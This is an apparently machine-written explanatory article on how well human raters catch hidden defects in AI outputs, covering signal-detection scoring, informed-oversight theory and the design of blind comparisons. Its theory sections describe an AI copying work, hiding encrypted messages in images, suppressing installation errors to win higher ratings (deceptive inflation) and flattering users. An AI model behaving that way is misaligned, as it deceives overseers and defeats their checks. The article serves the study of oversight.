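# How well human raters detect hidden defects in AI outputs

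## What counts as a hidden defect and how detection is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code on request. Companies ask people, called raters, to judge samples of this output, and use the judgements to choose between models, train new ones and find faults. Raters usually see little besides the output and often have only a few minutes for each one. This is enough to tell whether an answer is fluent and on topic, but may be far too little to tell whether the figures are right, whether the cited sources support the text, or whether the model copied it from somewhere. Research on hidden defects measures how many of these faults raters catch, and whether the outputs they prefer are actually better.

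### Who rates, and what for

Many raters are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks over the internet. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited theirs through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and filtered them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. Other raters know the field, such as the computer science and electronic engineering students whom Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired to judge programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Ordinary users also rate outputs, for example on Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a request, read the replies of two models and pick the better one. Each pick is a preference vote, and developers use the accumulated votes to compare their models.

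Ratings can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect judgements on a set of outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model until its outputs earn high predicted scores. The second model is the reward model: it takes in a request and an output and returns one number, r. Developers usually fit it to preference votes with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

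P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point above answer B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the votes can't determine how good an answer is in absolute terms, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An answer loses no votes for a fault that raters never notice, so the votes don't train the reward model to penalise that fault unless it tends to occur with something raters do notice.

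The most obvious use of human raters is quality control, where staff or contractors check a deployed model's outputs for errors. In the study by Jain and colleagues, for example, raters checked single sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, add auditing, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Their raters judged, among other things, whether an AI agent's plan was safe to carry out.

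### Kinds of hidden defect

A hidden defect is a fault that lowers an output's real quality but is not noticeable on an ordinary reading. Whether a defect is hidden depends on the reader, since a chemist immediately sees a chemistry mistake that a layperson would miss, so it is more useful to sort defects by what anyone would need to see them.

Raters can detect some defects from the output alone. For example, a travel plan might put the visitor in Rome on Tuesday morning and, two pages later, in Naples at the same time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, list this as "contradiction", one of ten error types they asked crowdworkers to mark. A related defect, usually called intrinsic hallucination, is an output that conflicts with a text the user supplied. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives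 the example of a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document places it in Paris. A rater can catch this by comparing the summary with the source, but the source may be long. Wen and colleagues gave their question-answering raters three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Other defects can be found only by checking outside evidence. An answer may give the wrong year for a treaty in the same tone as the correct years around it. Or it may claim that a drug prevents strokes and cite a real clinical trial that measured only blood pressure. Someone has to read the trial to find that out, and until then the citation makes the claim look better supported. Many authors classify invented claims as extrinsic hallucinations, meaning that the input neither supports nor refutes them, but definitions vary. *HalluLens* (2025) defines the term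 by conflict with the model's training data and treats factual accuracy separately.

Raters can confirm some defects only if they know how the output was produced. A model may present a paragraph from a textbook as its own work. A travel assistant may recommend a hotel because the owner paid for the mention. An assistant may call a business plan strong because the user said she was proud of it, when it would have called the same plan weak had she sounded doubtful. This last defect is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Every sentence in these outputs may be true, but they all have undisclosed dependence, meaning that the output relies on something in its input or sources without revealing it. Some of these defects are impossible to detect from the text alone. A single case of an assistant conceding to a user is weak evidence of sycophancy,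 since the user may have been right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) therefore measures over many exchanges how often a model concedes to users who are wrong and how often to users who are right.

Omissions can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, an answer about a painkiller might leave out the warning for people with kidney disease without saying anything false. A doctor would notice the omission at once, but most people would have to look up the drug to know that anything was missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer found were all deletions, though this is evidence about AI reviewers rather than people.

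In principle, raters can find bugs in code from the output alone, because the whole program is visible. But few people can trace every path through a program by reading it, so they run it on a few inputs instead. A routine that sorts short lists correctly but fails on lists with repeated entries will pass if nobody tests a list with repeated entries.

### Noticing, marking down, voting against

Whether raters notice a defect, whether they mark the output down for it, and whether they vote against the output are separate questions, and a study that answers one leaves the others open. Suppose two answers tell the history of the Suez Canal, and the better written one gives the wrong opening year. A rater may miss the error, or notice it but take it for a slip and still give the answer four points out of five. She may take a point off but still vote for the answer because the other one is muddled.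 A rater who misses the error may also vote against the answer because it is too long.

Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors, yes or no, and a different group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the quality score. Using separate groups kept the error marking from influencing the quality scores. But it also means that if factual errors lowered the scores only slightly, the people giving the scores may have missed the errors, or they may have seen them and not much cared. The regression also includes only errors that crowdworkers spotted, so it leaves out any that they all missed.

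To separate noticing a defect from acting on it, a study has to measure both in the same raters. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve experts score teaching videos, first unaided and then with an AI judge's scores visible, some of which the researchers had shifted by at least two points. The experts stated how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. Their agreement indicates whether they noticed the altered scores, and their revisions show whether they moved towards those scores anyway.

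### Gold labels

To score raters, researchers first need a gold label for each output, which is the verdict they treat as correct. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people had chosen the right answer without a time limit. For the programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators compared each answer with a stored list of accepted answers and consulted outside sources only if the list did not settle it.

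Planting errors is the most direct method, because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. But not every planted error is usable. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores because an expert could not verify the errors from the video itself.

Gold labels can be wrong, and a rater who judges those items correctly is then marked wrong. Shi and colleagues admitted a dataset to their collection only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate. That rule is strict by the standards of the field, yet a flawless rater would score only 90% against labels at that limit. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for programs that check citations, listed 52 real papers as invented until an audit corrected the labels. Before the correction, anyone who rightly accepted those papers would have been scored as missing a fake citation.

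Some studies keep only the items on which their annotators agree, as *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) does. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes the hardest items, so the results may look better than they would on the full set.

### Catch rates and false alarms

With gold labels in hand, three rates describe what a rater does:

- The catch rate is the share of defective outputs that the rater flags as defective.
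- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater flags as defective.
- The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of defective outputs that the rater accepts, or one minus the catch rate.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a rater detects defects. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong. Rater A accepts everything, while Rater B flags 12 of the wrong outputs and 12 of the 80 sound ones. Both raters are 80% accurate, but only Rater B detected any defects.

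| | Wrong outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rater B | 12 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 80% | 60% | 15% | 40% |

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. Rater A accepts every output without checking, so A judges only the 80 sound ones correctly. Rater B judges 12 of the wrong outputs and 68 of the sound ones correctly, so both raters have an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy also changes with the share of defective outputs, even if the raters behave exactly as before. With 50 wrong outputs in 100, A's accuracy drops to 50% and B's to 72.5%. With 5 in 100, A reaches 95% and B about 84%, so the rater who checks nothing appears to be the better rater.

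Papers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong output that the rater judged correct. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* and *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), both about automatic detectors, use it for a correct output marked as wrong, because the detector is looking for errors. Rater A therefore has a false positive rate of 100% in the first sense and 0% in the second. "False alarm" is also ambiguous, since *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses it for cases where people believe a false statement.

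Small scoring decisions also affect the results. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct and counted only answers above 50% as acceptance, so a rater who answered exactly 50% for a wrong output was credited with catching it. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer regardless of the gold label.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

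A rater can raise her catch rate to 100% by flagging everything. The catch rate alone therefore cannot show skill, and this limits Litvak's test of AI reviewers, which did not measure false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to experiments on the senses, combines the two rates in one measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the underlying picture. Applied to raters, it runs as follows. Each output gives the rater some impression of wrongness, which one can place on a line. The impressions from sound outputs form a bell curve, and those from defective outputs form another of the same width, further along. The rater flags whatever falls beyond a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d' (read "d prime"):

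d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For rater B, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.15) is −1.036, so d' is 0.253 − (−1.036), or about 1.29. A rater who flags at random has a d' of 0, and one who catches 90% of defects with a 10% false-alarm rate has a d' of 2.56.

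The criterion c measures the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means a lean towards accepting, and B's is about 0.39. Suppose B's employer tells her to be stricter, and she lowers her threshold until she flags 30% of sound outputs. With d' still at 1.29, her catch rate rises from 60% to about 78%, even though she is no better at telling defective outputs from sound ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports both d' and c for this reason. Its training session showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have just taught them to answer "AI" more often.

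The d' formula fails for rater A, who flagged nothing, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count before calculating the rates, as in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). This barely changes B's d', from 1.29 to 1.26, but it gives A a d' of about 0.52. A's score is above zero only because there were 20 outputs of one kind and 80 of the other. A low d' from a small study is therefore not very informative without the raw counts.

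The scoring above is for a single rater, but many studies score a panel. Shi and colleagues, for example, use the most common answer of three people. Three raters like B, judging independently and deciding by majority, would catch about 65% of the wrong outputs and flag only 6% of the sound ones, for a d' of about 1.93. The gain would be smaller if the raters tended to miss the same errors.

When raters give graded judgements, such as Dong and colleagues' agreement scores, researchers often report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item looks more suspect to the rater than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Assuming two bell curves of equal width, B's d' of 1.29 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82.

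## Why some defects cannot be judged from the output alone

More time or better training raises a rater's d' only if she can see a difference between sound and defective outputs. Some defects make no visible difference to the output, and others make a difference that would take far more work to find than she can do. Theorists studied this problem well before chatbots were common, mostly using hypothetical machines.

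### The informed oversight problem

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how an overseer can train a machine to do its best at work the overseer cannot fully check. This informed oversight problem can arise even if the machine is less intelligent than its overseer. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) credits Christiano with the point that some bad actions, such as plagiarism, are easier to carry out than to detect.

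In *Informed oversight*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) describes an agent A that produces an output y and an overseer B that examines y and gives a reward B(y). Training makes A better at earning that reward. B cares about the true value U(y) but can only estimate it, so B(y) is a safe target for training only if A cannot predict B's errors.

Suppose A writes essays and B marks them out of ten, with random errors of up to two points. A cannot tell in advance which essays will benefit, so its best policy is still to write good ones. But if B reliably gives 8 points to copied essays that are worth 2, and 7 points to original essays that are worth 7, A earns more by copying. As jessicat points out, B can make such errors even if it is smarter than A, because A may go through steps in choosing its output that never occur to B.

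Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* retells an example from Christiano in which A has a large library and must write an original critical analysis on some topic. B sets A's reward but can look at only a small fraction of the books when doing so. If A copies its analysis from a book that B never opens, B sees a good essay and rewards A for it.

The other examples come from Taylor's page. In one, A works on a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, finds one, and outputs only part of it. The output is good if someone could complete it. B can solve the puzzle too, but will usually arrive at a different solution, which says nothing about whether A's part can be completed. (On an ordinary nine-by-nine grid a computer could simply try, so the example needs a very large puzzle.)

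Next, A draws pictures of cats, and B wants to be sure they contain no hidden messages. A digital picture stores the brightness of each point as a binary number, and nobody can see a change in the last digit. In a picture without a message, those last digits are random. A could replace them with a message encrypted for a third party, which would also look random to anyone without that party's private key. B therefore has to give a picture with a message the same score as one without.

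The last example uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 binary digits. Computing the string is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the input. Suppose B wants a string that comes from an input beginning with 111. A can pick such an input and hash it, but B sees only digits that look random. Or suppose B wants a string that does not come from any short input beginning with 111. A is meant to pick the digits at random, and B cannot tell whether it did.

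A score B that depends only on the output gives each output y a single number, B(y). If an honest and a dishonest process can both produce y, both get that score, and no choice of B can favor one over the other. Strictly, the unfinished Sudoku is a different case, because an overseer with unlimited computing power could find out whether it can be completed. But a real overseer has to give the same average score to outputs it cannot tell apart, so the effect on training is much the same. If the dishonest process is also easier to learn, training will probably produce it first.

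The examples differ in what A could prove. An unsigned comment on the Arbital copy of *Informed oversight* points out that A can justify its Sudoku answer by handing over the full solution, and its first kind of hash string by handing over the input. B can then withhold the reward unless A provides the proof. For the cat picture and the second kind of hash string, A has no short proof of honesty. It could only prove that it had cheated, which would lower its reward. Plagiarism is similar, because naming the copied book proves copying, but proving originality requires reading the whole library. Similarly, a chatbot can show that a source supports its claim by quoting the passage, but it has no comparable way to show that it would have praised a business plan just as warmly if the user had sounded doubtful.

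### Showing the process and paying for explanations

The most direct remedy is to let B see how A arrived at y. If B has all the information that A used, A should have no way to predict B's errors. This works well when the relevant steps are recorded. A log of the files that an assistant opened would settle many cases of copying, though not if the model had memorised the book in training. For anything that happens inside the model, B has to understand A's internals, and jessicat would prefer a solution that assumes less. Taylor and colleagues surveyed the methods available in 2016 for making machine learning systems more transparent and judged that none yet dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its overseers.

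Christiano suggested that A produce a report along with each output, and that B also reward A for how informative the report is. For a story, the report could list the works that the story copies from or refers to. But reporting copying also lowers the story's score. Suppose a story earns 10 points if B thinks it original and 2 if B knows that A copied it. If A copies, it gets 10 by staying silent or 2 plus the reward for the report by disclosing, so it gains from disclosing only if the reward exceeds 8. But an original story with nothing to disclose also gets 10, so with any reward above 8, A does best by copying and then reporting it. The comment on Arbital makes the general point that an agent that also picks the action will pick actions that give it a lot to explain.

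In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes a fix in which B scores each output before reading its report, using everything it learned from earlier reports, and rewards only new information. If A finds a trick, it can be rewarded once for the trick and once for explaining it. If A tries the same trick again, B recognises it and gives neither reward. Because training treats each output separately, A gains nothing by saving an explanation for later.

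This depends on explanations that carry over to new cases. A report that names one copied book helps B detect copying from that book only, whereas a report on how A disguises copied text might expose many cases at once. Saunders also expects such reports to be hard to train, since each type is rewarded only once. There may also be a period when A can carry out a trick but cannot yet explain it, and B would not notice anything wrong during that time. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody knows what form the report should take in general, since a list of sources, for example, exposes plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture.

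### Random audits with large penalties

Saunders's other proposal accepts that B will miss most cheating and makes up for it with the size of the penalty. Let g be what A gains by cheating, p the probability that B detects it, and L the penalty. Cheating does not pay if

pL > g

Suppose the library has 100,000 books, A copies from one of them, and B compares the essay with 100 books picked at random. Then p, the chance that B checks the copied book, is 1/1000. If copying gains A one point, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 points to deter it. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

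In principle the method works for any p above zero, but the penalty becomes impractically large as p shrinks. B could try to catch a forbidden hash string by guessing the input that produced it. If 100 binary digits of that input are unknown, a random guess succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts, so the penalty would have to be above 10^30 points.

False alarms limit the penalty much sooner. Two honest critics of the same play may make the same observation in similar words, and an audit may take this for copying. Let f be the audit's false-alarm rate. Honest work then loses fL on average, and cheating fails to pay only if

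(p − f)L > g

If the catch rate p is 1/1000 and the false-alarm rate f is 1/2000, the penalty L has to exceed 2,000 points. At that level, an honest essay loses one point on average, as much as a cheat stood to gain. If f is as high as p, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. An audit with a tiny catch rate therefore needs an even smaller false-alarm rate, which is hard for people comparing texts by eye to achieve.

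Large penalties also make an honest agent too cautious. Saunders imagines an agent choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. The Shakespeare essay might accidentally resemble one of the many books about him, so the agent writes about the blog post even if the overseer would value the Shakespeare essay more. An agent unsure of what is forbidden will also prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which makes later audits less effective.

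The designers also have to know p, the probability that a copied essay is penalized. If they believe it is 1/1000 and set the penalty L at 1,001 points, but it is really 1/10,000, the expected penalty is about 0.1 points and copying still gains 0.9. Saunders suggests using a low estimate of p to be safe, which makes the penalties harsher. He also assumes that the agent understands the penalty scheme. An agent that learns purely by trial and error might not, because with p at 1/1000 it has a 37% chance of copying 1,000 essays without being penalized.

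### Raters who see part of what happened

AI assistants now carry out long tasks on a user's computer or on the web, but a rater may see only the final message or part of the log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes mathematically what training on such ratings rewards.

In their model, the full course of events s has a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation o, which may fit several courses of events, and holds a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each one is. (B now stands for the rater's belief, no longer for the overseer.) She then rates what she sees at its expected value under that belief:

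G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), summed over every possible course of events s′

The rater's preference votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected values instead of the true ones. If developers assume that raters see everything, their reward model will predict G_obs, and they will train the assistant to do what looks best to the rater.

The rater overestimates an outcome when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use this to define two failures, each by comparison with the policy (the assistant's way of acting) that is truly best:

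- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the results by more on average, and the policy's average rated value is higher.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the results by less on average, and the policy's average true value is lower.

They assume that a given state of affairs always looks the same to the rater. They then prove that a policy that is best by the ratings but not truly best must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that the ratings do not favour.

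One of their examples shows both. An assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software package. If it stops after the drivers, it scores 1 point. If it installs CUDA successfully, the total rises to 11. If the installation fails and the log shows the error, the total falls to −4. If the assistant suppresses the error message, the total is one point lower, at −5, because the user dislikes concealment. The rater sees only the log. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater cannot tell from it whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or suppressed a failure.

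The table gives each policy's average value in two of the cases Lang and colleagues simulated. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a suppressed failure when the log does not mention CUDA.

| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Rated value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Rated value (10% success, 90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
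| Install, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When an installation is equally likely to succeed or fail, the best policy is to install with errors logged. But a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure rates it at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives a logged failure. Suppressing errors therefore gets the highest rating, and she overestimates its results by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. This stops only when she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

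If the next installation has a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. A rater with 90% suspicion now treats a log without errors as a probable cover-up and rates it at −4.4. The rater gives the highest rating to an installation attempt that will probably fail, because its visible errors prove that the assistant is not hiding anything. The rater no longer underestimates the assistant, but the true value has dropped from 1 to −2.5. Because of this effect, called overjustification, telling raters to be more suspicious can make the assistant worse.

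Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what raters do not see, using four simulated cases and an artificial rater whose beliefs the learning program knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four. The corrected version chose the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues put one of these down to luck. It failed in the case of even odds and 50% suspicion, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the rater thinks both equally likely when she sees a success, her votes will be the same whether she values both at 11 points or values a success with error messages on at 1 and one with them off at 21, since the average is 11 either way. The program cannot work out which is true from any number of votes, and if it settles on 21 it will learn to suppress errors.

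Later papers extend this account. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works with raters' beliefs about particular features of what happened, which is more realistic than assuming beliefs about every detail. Its method is guaranteed to learn the right values only if the program's model covers the rater's actual beliefs, and ordinary RLHF fails that condition whenever those beliefs are wrong. *RLHS* (2025) addresses ratings given before the rater knows the outcome. A user who rates shopping advice before the product arrives may have seen the whole conversation and still be wrong about how the purchase will turn out. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats the agent and a monitor with partial evidence as two players who respond to each other.

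Lang and colleagues assume that raters weigh every possible course of events and vote according to the expected value, an assumption they call unrealistic for actual people. Their results also describe a policy trained to the optimum on unlimited votes, and real training stops well short of that. Most importantly, the theory takes the rater's beliefs as given. Whether the assistant in the first case learns to suppress errors depends on whether the rater's suspicion is above or below 83%, and no theorem can establish how suspicious real raters are or how often they are fooled.

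## How blind comparisons for hidden defects are designed

To measure how often hidden defects fool real raters, experimenters give raters outputs whose defects are already known to the experimenters. In a blind comparison, the raters do not know which system or condition produced each output. If they still treat defective and sound outputs differently, the defect should be the reason, provided the outputs don't also differ in length, tone or position on the screen. Most of the design work goes into ruling out these other differences.

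### Choosing and obtaining the defect

The choice of defect comes first because it determines what raters need to see. A rater can find an invented citation only by looking it up, so researchers studying invented citations have to decide whether to let raters look citations up.

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, planted errors in answers to Korean questions that people had scored above four out of five. An annotator inserted false information, changing as little as one word or as much as a paragraph. The original answer serves as the sound version, and the two differ only at the error.

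Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used invented grading errors to test whether teachers correct unfair grades. They also had ChatGPT grade exercises and checked that the invented errors were like the ones it made.

Naturally occurring errors avoid this problem, but someone has to find them first. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves to estimate how many the crowdworkers had missed. Their estimate leaves out any errors they missed too.

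Experimenters test for undisclosed dependence with counterfactual pairs, changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the output changes, because they can't plant this defect by editing the output. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses ready-made prompts in which a user profile expresses an opinion before a multiple-choice question about philosophy, language research or politics. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) first keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly, even with the answer options swapped, and then looks for those where a stated wrong opinion changes the answer. This avoids mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, but it can exclude most of the questions. For one model, only 12 usable examples remained in the condition where the user pushed back without giving an opinion.

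### Errors that reviewers cannot find

Son and colleagues started with 106 answers and set aside 18, such as imaginary stories, that were unsuitable for factual errors. An annotator inserted factual errors into the other 88. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. Son and colleagues kept only the 54 that all three called false and discarded the other 34 (39%) because the reviewers could not identify the error.

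Such a check is reasonable because an altered sentence may happen to be true. But these reviewers were judging the altered passage itself, and if they could not see that it was false, a rater reading the whole answer would probably miss it too. The check therefore removes the errors that are hardest to detect.

Keeping only the planted errors that three independent reviewers all spot can greatly raise the measured catch rate. Suppose that readers spot half of the planted errors 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average catch rate of 60%. The chance that all three reviewers spot an error is 0.9³, or 73%, for an easy one and 0.3³, or 3%, for a hard one. Almost all the remaining errors are therefore easy, and raters with the same ability as the reviewers catch 88% of them.

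To avoid this, experimenters can check each planted error against the source that shows it to be false, and keep it whether or not reviewers notice it. Such a check was possible in this case because the annotator had to mark and explain each change. Experimenters who still want to drop some items can report results with and without them.

### Matching length and style

Raters react to tone as well as content. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in the authoritative answers. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. If the defective outputs in a study are more assertive than the sound ones, raters will seem worse at detecting the defect than they are.

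Instructions about style can also change the content. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and tended to give shorter answers with fewer claims that could be wrong. Son and colleagues instead edited finished answers, which has fewer side effects.

Length is hard to match even when researchers try. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked models to write texts about as long as the human texts they would be compared with. The AI encyclopedia paragraphs and persuasive essays were 7% and 10% shorter on average, but the AI news summaries were 22% longer, at 44 words against 36. Without labels, raters preferred the AI version in 55% of the summary comparisons and 51% of the others. They also correctly guessed which summary a person had written 57% of the time, against 50% for the other texts. Length may not explain why the results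 for summaries differed, but the mismatch means it can't be ruled out.

### Hiding the source

Zhu and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the effect of labels. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them a human text and an AI text, either unlabelled, correctly labelled or with the labels swapped. They collected 16,200 judgements and allowed each rater only one labelling condition for each kind of text. The table gives the share of raters who preferred the text actually written by a person.

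| Text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive essays | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report that raters favoured texts labelled as human by over 30%, measured as a relative increase. For the rephrased paragraphs, the share preferring these texts rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third. When the labels were swapped, most raters preferred the AI text, which they believed to be human.

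Raters who saw no labels had to guess which text a human had written before they chose the better one. Their guesses were related to their preferences, and having to guess first may have influenced their choice, so it is safer to ask about the source last.

Labels can also change what people do about an error. Goulas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to one of four versions of a grading task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

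When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from an AI about 1.6 points. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the 95% interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

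The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade. The experiment therefore measures how far they defer to a label when the error is easy to see. Their ability to find a hidden error could be quite different.

Labels have no effect on persuasion in some other settings. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether or not the label named an AI as the author, and most participants believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*).

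A label naming the source may lower raters' opinion of a text, make them less likely to catch an AI's mistake, or have no effect. Researchers can't predict the effect well enough to correct for it afterwards, so they have to hide the source or give every output the same label. Using the same label throughout makes sense for a study of ordinary chatbot users, who know they are reading an AI's answer.

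### Randomising the order

Position also affects people's choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. If the defective output always appears on the left, a preference for the right looks like detection. Experimenters therefore randomise the sides separately for each pair. Randomising the order of the pairs is also sensible, because raters get tired.

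Answer order can also skew multiple-choice tests of models. In the language-research questions that *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* uses, the answer that matches the user's opinion is option A in 163 of 300 cases. A model that always picked A would appear to follow the user 54% of the time.

### Whether raters stand by their choices

Wu also tested raters for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has reversed their choice. Fifty Prolific workers each picked the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, Wu showed the worker the chosen response and asked for the reason. Four times per worker, Wu showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that labeled it as the worker's choice. The workers noticed 18 of these 200 swaps, or 9%.

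In 42 of the 200 cases, the workers gave reasons that fitted the swapped response, which they had just rejected. In 69 cases the reasons fitted the response they had chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Some workers may therefore have noticed a swap without reporting it, so the true rate of noticing may be above 9%.

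Even so, the votes were not necessarily arbitrary. The page displayed only one response, without its original A or B label, and the workers had no personal stake in these short texts. But the experiment means that a rater's explanation is poor evidence for her vote, since many raters will explain the opposite vote just as readily. A better check is to show some pairs twice, with the sides reversed, and count how often the rater picks the same response.

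### Single ratings or pairs

Single ratings are closer to ordinary use, where people see one answer at a time. They can also be cheaper, although *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that they are inefficient for ordering items of similar quality. But raters use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of ones and fives each expert gave ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings were more alike when they compared items in pairs.

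Showing outputs in pairs also makes detection easier. Rater B from the earlier example, with her AUC of 0.82, would pick out the defective output in 82% of pairs. If she judged outputs one at a time and half were defective, she would get at most 74% right. Both percentages reflect the same ability, so raw success rates are not comparable across formats.

Seeing a second output may also help raters find the error. Son and colleagues gave their 54 corrupted answers to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each identified 9 of the errors. When the judges also had the original answers, they identified 26 and 32 respectively. People may well benefit in the same way, but users rarely see a correct version of the answer they are reading.

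Comparing outputs in pairs can distort judgments when the outputs differ in style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges favoured assertive, wordy and sycophantic answers more strongly in pairs than in single ratings, even when told to assess only whether the answer followed the request. Studies that use pairs therefore need to match the style of the outputs more closely.

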